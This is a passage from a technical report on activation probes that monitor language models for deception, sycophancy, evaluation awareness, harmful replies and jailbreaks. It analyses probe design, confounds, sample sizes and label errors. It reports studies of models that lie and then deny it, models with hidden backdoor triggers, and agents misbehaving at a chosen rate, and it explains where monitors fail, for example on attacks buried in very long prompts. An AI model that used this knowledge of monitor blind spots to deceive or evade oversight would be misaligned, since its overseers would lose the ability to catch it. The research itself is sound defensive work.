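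Ordinary held-out tests cannot reveal this problem. Jayabahu compared two ally-only probes fitted in Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts. Both classified held-out ally prompts perfectly, but on the same set of rival prompts, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Four designs and the tokens they read

Developers of safety probes build contrast pairs in several ways, each of which holds some features constant and leaves others free to vary with the label. The choice of tokens affects which of the varying features the probe can use.

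| Design | What differs within a pair | Tokens read | Likely confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no self-report | the answer | the answer token | other effects of "yes" and "no" |
| Honest or deceptive instruction | the system prompt | an unfinished fact | role-play, obedience |
| "Did you lie?" | the instruction and the model's reply | the yes/no answer to the question | the instruction, the word "yes" |
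| Matched prompts | the request | the end or the whole of the prompt | words typical of one class |

The two-text probe that Anthropic published in 2024 is an early example of the self-report design. To compute the direction, the researchers read the last token of each text, which is the "yes" or "no". In testing, they read the last token of the user's prompt, before the model replied. The probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" detected prompts that would trigger the model's hidden behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from six handwritten questions or fifty generated ones also exceeded 0.99.

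With a single pair there is no averaging, so every difference between the two answers enters w. The control experiments suggest that the method still worked because the hidden trigger changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Probes built from questions with an obvious answer but no direct link to the hidden behaviour scored up to 0.987. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers suspect that the large change was partly a by-product of how they inserted the trigger, so the result is weak evidence about models that become deceptive in other ways.

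In the instruction design, which Natarajan and colleagues use, the developer inserts the same factual statement once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one, as though the model had written it. The probe reads only the statement, without its last five tokens. If it also read the system prompt, it could succeed by recognising words such as "honest" and "deceptive". Omitting the last five tokens removes the ending that would reveal whether the statement is true. For example, at "The blue whale is the...", the model could still continue truthfully or falsely.

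The two halves of each pair have identical text at every token the probe reads, so their activations differ only because the model's attention layers carry information forward from the system prompt. This removes the content of the statement as a confound, but the instruction still differs in the same way in every pair. If a deceptive instruction also makes the model play a role or comply with an unusual request, the probe's direction w will include those effects along with any intention to deceive. Each half is also labeled only by which instruction the model received.

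Cooney and colleagues built their "did you lie?" probe from conversations in which the model says which country a famous city is in and then answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A system prompt tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The probe reads only the second answer, by which point the model has had to assess its first. They kept only questions whose answer the model knew and discarded honest runs in which it falsely confessed.

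The runs with a denial matter for the same reason as the longer benign prompts in the length example. If the model confessed after every lie, the probe could separate lying runs from honest ones by the word "yes" or "no" alone. With denials included, both kinds of run can end in "no", but the balance is incomplete because "yes" still occurs only after a lie.

A probe for a property of the user's request reads the prompt. XSTest's matched prompts share an alarming word, and Tsatsos's probes read only the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs to detect whether a model is responding to a test. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request for help and once as part of an evaluation, with matching style, length and topic. This matching makes many confounds unlikely, but only one prompt in each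 pair contains words that refer to testing, and a probe could respond to those words alone.

For each of three behaviours, Bajwa and Poesio follow the general rule of reading the tokens where the behaviour occurs. For high-stakes situations, they read all the words of the prompt, since any of them can raise the stakes. They leave out the chat template's formatting tokens, which diluted the signal because they were the same in both classes and made up 53% of each example on average.

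Their pairs for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, show how a confound can survive an attempt to remove it. Both halves of a pair contain the same claim, and the probe reads only the reply. If every candid reply disagreed with the user, the labels for agreement and sycophancy would be identical. To prevent this, 29% of the candid class consists of replies agreeing with users who were right. In a difference of means, however, this only narrows the gap in agreement rate between the classes from 100 to 71 percentage points.

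### The designs on the same tests

Developers usually test each design on their own data, so the designs are hard to compare. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight published probes on Llama 3.3 70B and gave them the same tests. The model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false.

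Another test compared true answers that disobeyed the user's instructions with false answers that followed them. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer is in round brackets while the wrong answer is in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Direction set | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
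|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no self-report pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus ordered falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction probe and the "did you lie?" probe did well when the two answers had different system prompts, but scored below chance when the answers shared one. In the data used to compute both probes' directions, the system prompt differs with the label. The probe trained on true and false statements had no such cue, and its performance barely dropped when the system prompt was shared. It still failed the obedience test, because the user asks for a fact in its training data, so a true statement is also the obedient reply.

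The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. The false answer is the obedient one in these examples, which make up a third of the direction set. By the formula above, a difference of means would therefore still keep about a third of the obedience gap, if the gap is equally large in every format. They instead used logistic regression, which also has to classify the added third correctly and so can reduce the weight on obedience further.

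The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The persona results are better evidence, although the new direction set also included one more topic. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC with a shared persona prompt was only 0.171.

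These tests also depend on a particular definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false claim as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the claim fits the persona. A developer who wants to detect only strategic deception might not want a probe to flag a fictional character's false claims.

### How much does the choice of pair matter?

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the choice of instruction pair matters compared with other decisions in building a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, set of facts, layer and rule for choosing tokens. They measured each probe's AUROC on 150 examples from three deception datasets, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each of the four choices. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

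| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The facts matter so little because both halves of a pair contain the same fact, so most of its effect cancels, while the effect of the instruction remains. The shares also depend on the range of options the researchers tried. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but compared only three layers, and nearly all their datasets consisted of short factual statements. Testing a very early layer, or a direction set of real conversations, might have given the choices of layer and dataset larger shares.

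Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Their result is also consistent with the probes detecting role-play or obedience, because those also change with the instruction and not with the fact. They found that the probe with the default instruction pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests that it detects more than deceptive intent.

They then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and giving in to pressure. On ten test datasets, the default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on validation data raised the mean to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset in which the model has an incentive to deny facts it knows, where a pair about pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

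The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the pairs. To check how stable the choice was, they split each dataset in half at random. The best pair on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. In another test, on generated examples of each kind of deception, the pair written for that kind beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. Matching the pair to the target therefore seems to help, though not always.

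Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied pairs on 31 open models (their list of results has 32). They kept the rest of the method the same and tested the probes on prompted lies with many different motives. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for ten models and fell for nineteen, and some of these changes were much larger than the change in the median. For example, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the closely related Qwen 3.6 27B.

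The wording of the follow-up question made a similar difference. The original question, "Did you lie?", had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while asking whether the model had been honest or whether its answer was truthful gave 0.79. The differences were again larger within individual models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the original question scored 0.87 and the honesty question 0.73, but on Gemma 2 9B the truthfulness question was best, at 0.79 against 0.70 for the original.

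Together, the two studies show that the choice of pair can matter a great deal, but that more variety does not reliably improve a probe. These findings are compatible because a large share of variance shows that pairs differ in quality, but not which ones are good. A difference of means over several kinds of pair averages their directions, so if only one kind suits the target, the others weaken the useful direction. Logistic regression, one of the classifiers that Cooney and colleagues tried, also has to fit one direction to all the kinds.

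The comparison is limited because Natarajan and colleagues report AUROC, while Cooney and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold set on Alpaca replies. Some of the gains and losses on individual models may come from a better or worse threshold rather than a change in how well the probe ranks examples. Either way, a developer cannot assume that the best pair for one model will be best for another, and needs to test candidate pairs on the monitored model with labelled examples of the behaviour the probe should catch.

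### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Telling a model to deceive is a convenient way to build contrast pairs, but a deployed model that deceives its users will often have received no such instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares deception with and without an instruction in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed set, the prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only describes a situation with an incentive to deceive, and another language model judges whether the reply was deceptive.

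| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructed | instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| spontaneous | instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| spontaneous | spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| instructed | spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than probes trained on instructed deception, partly because spontaneous deception is harder to detect. Compared with a probe trained on the test setting, accuracy fell by about 2% when probes trained on spontaneous deception were tested on instructed deception, and by about 4% in the reverse direction. The asymmetry was much clearer when the probe had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while one trained on spontaneous examples identified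 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

The cosine between the two settings' directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. This fits the algebra, in which the two directions share a component and each also contains something specific to its own examples. In the instructed set, that could be the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous set. Luikham offers two other explanations: spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces that force the probe to learn a more general feature, or its noisier labels may make the probe less likely to rely on details of the setting. The study covers one model and does not distinguish between these explanations.

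The choice of token also mattered. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 at the last token of the prompt, so almost all of the signal appeared after the model began its reply. Anthropic's probe could work at that position because a trigger in the prompt had already determined what the model would do.

A pair can also compare two models instead of two texts. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi describe a direction that separates a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its base model with an AUROC of 1.000. They tested whether it could warn of harmful actions before the model took them. The direction's score crossed the threshold in none of the 143 contexts they audited, and in none of 342 further cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action. A lower threshold might have caught some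 of these, but the AUROC measured only how well the direction distinguished the two models, not how well it distinguished safe from unsafe moments within one model.

A probe trained on pairs that contrast what a model believes with what it says can detect only a conflict between the two. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that such a probe will miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right.

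### Checking the words in the pairs

A developer can check for obvious confounds before computing any activations by training a classifier on word counts alone and testing whether it can tell the two halves of a pair apart. Both halves of the test pair have to be left out of training. If one half remained, the classifier would have been trained on nearly the same words with the opposite label, which would push its prediction the wrong way and make the pairs look less confounded than they are.

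One developer used a word-count classifier to check 25 pairs of coding and email tasks, built for a probe that detects when an agent is working out how to misbehave at a chosen low rate. The developer had decided in advance that an AUROC above 0.75 would be too high for this classifier. It reached 0.90, helped by words such as "divide", "hex" and "ascii", which appeared in the instructions for calculating when to misbehave. The probe reached 0.94 overall, but only 0.83 on the email tasks.

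On those tasks, the probe did worse than the word-count classifier did on the full set of pairs. The comparison is rough, because the classifier used the prompts while the probe used the model's responses, and there is no separate word-count result for email. One unusual pair gives more direct evidence of a confound. Its harmless prompt stated the steps of a calculation, while its harmful prompt only implied them, and the probe ranked the two in the wrong order.

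The result of such a check depends on which text the classifier reads. Both halves of an instruction pair contain the same statement, so word counts on the statement alone can do no better than chance. If the classifier reads the system prompts, the words "honest" and "deceptive" reveal the label. The activations carry information from earlier text, so the check should cover all the text up to the last token the probe uses. A high score shows that the probe could be relying on the same words, though it does not prove that it is. A low score is weaker evidence, because word counts miss differences in word order, tone and meaning that a language model can represent.

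## How many examples does a probe need, and of which kinds?

Balancing the contrast pairs removes consistent differences between the classes, but a small direction set also contains accidental differences. If the developer averages only a few unsafe examples, the class mean partly reflects which prompts they happened to pick. More examples reduce this sampling error, but they may not help with kinds of conversation that the direction set leaves out.

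### Sampling error in the direction

Let δ be the difference between the class means that a developer would get with unlimited examples from the same source. δ includes any consistent confound, which more examples from that source do not remove.

Suppose that activations scatter around their class mean with the same variance σ² in each of d coordinates, independently. This is called round noise, because it has no preferred direction. The mean of n₊ unsafe examples then has an error of variance σ²/n₊ in each coordinate, and the mean of n₋ benign examples has one of σ²/n₋. The two variances add up, so the difference of means is

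w = δ + ε, with an expected ‖ε‖² of dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

In thousands of dimensions, a random vector such as ε is almost perpendicular to δ. The squared length of w is therefore close to ‖δ‖² + ‖ε‖², and the cosine of the angle between w and δ follows from

cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

With 20 examples per class, d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 10, the error term is 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6. Then cos² is 100/509.6, so the cosine is 0.44 and the probe's direction is 64 degrees away from δ. With 200 examples per class, the error term falls to 41, the cosine rises to 0.84 and the angle shrinks to 33 degrees.

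A direction that is 64 degrees off can still rank prompts well. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the mean scores of the two classes are cos × ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations apart, which is 4.4 in this example. The table gives the AUROC on new prompts from the same source, for this gap and for a smaller one.

| Gap ‖δ‖ | Examples per class | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.999 |
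| 10 | 200 | 0.84 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

With a gap of 2, a perfect direction would reach an AUC of 0.92. To raise cos² between the estimated and true directions to one half, a developer needs 2dσ²/‖δ‖² examples per class, which is 82 for a gap of 10 and 2,048 for a gap of 2. The number of examples a probe needs therefore depends heavily on how strongly the model represents the property.

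Contrast pairs reduce the number of examples a probe needs, because subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. If the noise in the two halves has a correlation of ρ, the error term is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. They proved that the variance of such a direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, for both logistic regression and the difference of means. They kept the concept examples fixed, so adding random examples cannot remove the error caused by a small concept set.

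### Why real activations depart from the formula

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The participation ratio is a common measure of this. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. Noise with equal variance in all of 4,096 dimensions has a ratio of 4,096. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.4 at the final layer of GPT-2 small.

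Models differ a great deal in how concentrated their variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) traces the concentration to a few coordinates with very large values, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models like this one, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, whereas it takes hundreds in Llama-3-8B. The result also depends on the method of measurement. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) excluded extreme activations and found that the residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B had an effective rank of around 90% of its dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what a single layer adds to the stream in Llama and found that these contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions.

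When the variances are unequal, the total variance Σλᵢ replaces dσ² in the formula, and the result becomes less dependable. If the noise is Gaussian, the standard deviation of ‖ε‖² as a share of its mean is √(2/PR), where PR is the participation ratio. This is 2% for noise with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions and 120% when PR is 1.4. With a PR that low, two developers who each draw 20 examples per class from the same source could get directions of very different quality.

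A probe with the same cosine can perform much worse if a large share of the variance lies along one direction. Suppose the total variance is still 4,096, but half of it lies along a single direction perpendicular to δ and the other directions share the rest evenly. With 20 examples per class and a gap of 10, the formula still gives a cosine of 0.44. However, about half of the squared error now typically lies along the high-variance direction, which is also where new prompts vary most. The resulting spread in scores is much larger than the gap between the classes, and the AUROC falls from 0.999 to about 0.54. Normalisation can reduce the problem if a few coordinates carry most of the variance.

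Discarding the low-variance directions would be a risky remedy, because they may hold information the model uses. When *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* kept only the 32 highest-variance directions of GPT-2's final layer, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 29 to 269.

### Each kind of conversation needs its own examples

The formula treats all examples as drawn from one source, but real traffic contains many kinds of conversation. Checkervarty measured how the number of examples a probe needs depends on those kinds. Its probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply does what the user asked. Most experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B.

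The test data consists of 14 evaluation sets, each covering one kind of conversation, with 6,462 conversations in all. Four sets cover high-stakes situations in chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to an agent that uses tools. Another four cover harmful replies. Each of the remaining six covers a different failure to follow instructions, such as refusing a harmless question or answering an earlier question again.

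Four language models wrote the training conversations. They worked either from a general prompt, which only defined the property, or from a detailed one, which also described the kinds in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random draws at each size, and fitted a curve to the results:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the floor the curve rises from, U is the level it approaches, and k controls its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is 2 when n = m.

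The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. The evaluation set, mainly through the property it tests, accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, while the choice of generator, monitored model and prompt together accounted for less than 10%. The medians are more trustworthy than any single estimate, because the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten on about a third of the curves.

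To find out why instruction-following needs more data, Checkervarty trained probes for each evaluation set on three versions of the same direction set: only conversations of the matching kind, all conversations, and all except the matching kind. The experiment used both generated conversations and real ones from the same sources as the evaluation sets. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for generated data and the second for real data.

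| Median result | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain left without the matching kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

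When the training data matched the test, the three properties needed similar numbers of examples, but they differed in how well one kind of example could substitute for another. A probe that learned about high-stakes situations from clinical documents could largely recognise them in other conversations. Training a probe on needless refusals helped it much less in detecting answers to the wrong question. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in transfer explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two properties on generated data, and 66% on real data.

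The finding helps explain why McKenzie and colleagues got good results. Their probes detect high-stakes situations, which is the property that transfers best of the three. Checkervarty's evaluation sets for this property also come from the McKenzie study. Developers should not expect equally good results for a property whose kinds have less in common.

Similarity between directions predicted transfer poorly. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of conversation and found that these directions were about equally close to perpendicular for all three properties. Yet when tested on the other kinds, the high-stakes directions had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the instruction-following directions. A direction can be largely specific to its own kind and still have enough in common with the others to separate the classes in other kinds.

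The half-gain size also doesn't measure how good the probe eventually becomes. Probes trained on real conversations of the matching kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, but those trained on generated conversations levelled off at median AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96. Adding more of the same generated text did not close this gap, while rewriting the generator's prompt could raise the level by as much as 0.23. In one case, where Llama-3.3-70B generated the examples from the general prompt, the mean AUROC for instruction-following fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

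### A transfer test without deployment data

A developer who has not yet seen any real traffic can still estimate whether the kinds substitute for each other. Checkervarty's test has four steps:

1. List the K kinds of conversation in which the property can occur.
2. Have a language model generate labelled examples of each, and record the kind of every example.
3. Train a probe on one kind, test it on the generated examples of the other kinds, and repeat this for every kind. Call the typical AUROC T.
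4. Calculate the multiplier R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The multiplier R estimates how many times as many mixed examples as matching ones a probe needs for the same progress. If transfer is perfect, T is 1 and so is R, because any example is as useful as a matching one. If transfer is no better than chance, T is 0.5 and R equals K, because only one example in K is useful. The rule is a straight line between these two cases. The half-gain size for the mixed set is R times the 7 to 17 examples that a single kind needs.

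For instruction-following, K is 6 and T on generated data is 0.80, which gives a multiplier of 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3. The estimated half-gain size is therefore between 21 and 51. The measured median was 117, so a developer relying on this estimate would have generated too little data. The multiplier came within a factor of two of the measured one for 12 of the 14 evaluation sets on real examples, but for only 8 of 13 on generated examples. A developer without deployment data has only generated examples, which tend to transfer better than real ones and so make the task look easier than it is.

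The test is more useful for comparing properties than for setting an exact budget. It ranked the three properties correctly on both kinds of data, although three is a small number, but it could not predict which kinds within one property would need the most examples. Half of the gain is also seldom enough. With the detailed prompt, the AUROC with 80 examples was within 0.06 of the AUROC with 590 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 0.08 to 0.21 lower for instruction-following.

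The test also depends on the developer's list of conversation types. If a type is missing, the relevant figure is the share of the gain that remains without examples of that type, which was only about half for instruction-following on real data.

### When unsafe examples are rare

Language models can generate any number of high-stakes conversations, but verified cases of a model deceiving its operators may be very scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether abundant benign examples can make up for that scarcity. They trained 13 types of probe to detect spam emails using Gemma 2 9B, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs.

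For each task, they compared a balanced direction set with one that had the same number of positive examples but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. The third row gives results for the email probes on text-message spam, which was not in their training data.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 50–150 positives |
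|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The sampling-error formula suggests why the gain is real but limited. With five examples in each class, the factor (1/n₊ + 1/n₋) is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 benign negatives, it is just over 0.2, and adding more negatives cannot bring it below 0.2. Unlimited negatives therefore reduce the sampling error of a difference of means only as much as doubling both classes from five to ten. In the round-noise example with a gap of 10, either change raises the cosine from 0.24 to 0.33.

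Adding negatives made the probes slightly worse on text messages at a 1% FPR, even with only a few positives. The extra negatives were all emails, so the probes learned more about how ordinary emails differ from spam emails, which may not carry over to another medium.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam from the few real positives. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at a 1% FPR by 0.104 for the best probes, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made performance worse, especially when the model had very few real examples to work from. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style.

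Spam is easy for a modern language model to recognize, and the researchers removed emails that the model misjudged. A rare form of misalignment may be harder to detect. The positive examples for each task also came from a single dataset, so the study shows only how well a probe trained on a handful of them detects similar cases.

### When the new prompts are much longer

The examples used to find a probe's direction can also leave out prompts of a certain length. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short cyberattack requests, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They tested the probes on attacks hidden in large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They chose the threshold using validation data that had no long prompts.

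| Probe | Training data | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | short | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | short | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | includes long | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in sliding windows | short | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | short | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

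The linear probe probably failed because it averages over all the tokens in a prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request gets 1/9,000 of the weight in the mean, however suspicious it looks. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but so many other tokens share the weight that it still missed most long attacks. A threshold set too high may also explain some of these misses, since the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts.

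Training on long prompts solved the problem for the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. The sliding-window probe did nearly as well without them. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute a short attack. Taking the maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more harmless passages that might score highly. The last probe in the table, which adds up the highest token score from each of 20 sets of weights, called heads, flagged most of the long benign prompts.

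A better architecture helped more with some changes in the data than with others. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their evidence on prompt length is direct, because they trained the same type of probe with and without long prompts. Their evidence on multi-turn attacks is only suggestive, because they did not vary the number of multi-turn examples in training.

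### Adding one family of attacks

Adding the missing kind of example to close gaps like these can have side effects. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK, a jailbreak detector that stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts and compares each new prompt with them. Unlike a linear probe, MTK has no single direction w.

At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and looks up the k nearest benign ones. If mⱼ malicious prompts are closer than the j-th nearest benign one, the layer's value is

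r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

The value r is the average position of the k nearest benign prompts in the sorted list. For example, if k is 2 and the nearest neighbours are benign, malicious and benign, the benign prompts are in positions 1 and 3, so r is 2. A second algorithm, an isolation forest, then flags prompts whose r values across the layers look unusual compared with those of benign prompts.

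The detector was poor at catching SAA, a family of jailbreaks that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-style ones, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each replacement, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. In each pair below, the first figure is the TPR on SAA and the second is the mean TPR on the other eleven families.

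| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.706 / 0.564 |
| Llama-3 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 1.000 / 0.727 |
| Mistral | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.324 / 0.095 |
| Vicuna | 0.011 / 0.563 | 0.009 / 0.559 | 1.000 / 0.492 |

On Llama-3, the new references raised detection of SAA from almost none of the test prompts to all of them, but mean detection of the other families fell by about six percentage points. The control shows that adding the SAA-style prompts caused this drop, not losing the old ones. On Llama-2, losing the old prompts caused the drop, since ordinary replacements lowered the mean for the other families just as much. On Mistral, the new references did not fix SAA detection, and the detector lost most of its ability to catch other attacks.

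The jump on Llama-3 is less surprising given that the detector, with its published settings, already had an AUROC of 0.918 on SAA. Most of these prompts scored above most benign ones but just below the threshold, so a moderate change in the scores could move the whole family across it.

Even a random redraw of the reference prompts can change detection results. On Mistral, detection of SAA varied from 0% to 100% across redraws, although the researchers kept the test prompts and the isolation forest fixed. A few stray items in the reference set can also shift the ranking.

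New examples would affect a linear probe differently. In MTK, a reference prompt affects a new prompt's value at a layer only if it is closer to the new prompt than the k-th nearest benign reference is. In a difference of means, replacing 200 of 800 unsafe examples moves the unsafe mean by a quarter of the distance between the average of the removed examples and the average of the added ones. This turns the direction w, so it can change the score of any prompt, including attacks that look nothing like SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the original 1,600 references. At a 5% FPR, it caught 47% of SAA prompts on Mistral and almost none on the other three models, but they ran the replacement experiment only on MTK.

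## What do wrong labels do to a probe and to its measured accuracy?

The sampling-error formula assumes that every example in the direction set is labeled correctly, but real datasets contain mistakes. A wrong label in the direction set can change what the probe detects, one in the threshold set can stop the probe from raising alarms, and one in the test set changes only the measured accuracy.

### Errors that shorten the direction and errors that turn it

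Let m₊ and m₋ be the true means of the unsafe and benign classes, and δ = m₊ − m₋. Suppose that a share a of the examples labelled unsafe are really benign, and a share b of those labelled benign are really unsafe. If the mislabelled examples are random members of their true class, the developer's two averages are (1 − a)m₊ + am₋ and (1 − b)m₋ + bm₊. Their difference is

w = (1 − a − b)δ

The direction becomes shorter but does not turn. Its length does not affect how prompts rank, and the quantile rule adjusts the threshold to the new scale. With unlimited examples, random errors would therefore do no harm as long as a + b stayed below 1. At 1 the labels contain no information, and above 1 the direction points backwards.

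In a small direction set, random label errors lower the cosine between w and δ, because the useful part of w shrinks while the sampling error stays about the same size. To reach the same cosine, a developer needs 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples. That is 1.56 times as many if a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, and four times as many if a quarter are wrong. In the earlier example with 20 examples per class and a gap of 10, errors in a tenth of each class lower the cosine from 0.44 to 0.37.

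Labeling errors that follow a pattern can change the direction a probe learns. Suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and half of each group contain an alarming word such as "kill". The first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a harmful prompt, and the second is 1 for a prompt with an alarming word. An annotator mislabels 20 benign prompts as harmful, either because they clicked the wrong button at random or because all 20 contain an alarming word.

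| Benign prompts labelled harmful | Mean of "harmful" class | Mean of "benign" class | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) | (1, 0) |
| 20 at random, 10 with an alarming word | (0.83, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) | (0.83, 0) |
| 20 with an alarming word | (0.83, 0.58) | (0, 0.38) | (0.83, 0.21) |

The careless annotator's errors only shorten w, while the errors of the annotator who judges by vocabulary turn it 14 degrees towards alarming words. More labels from the second annotator would not turn it back. The effect on scores depends on how strongly the model represents alarming words. If an alarming word moved the activation more than twice as far as harm does, a benign prompt with such a word would score higher than a harmful prompt without one.

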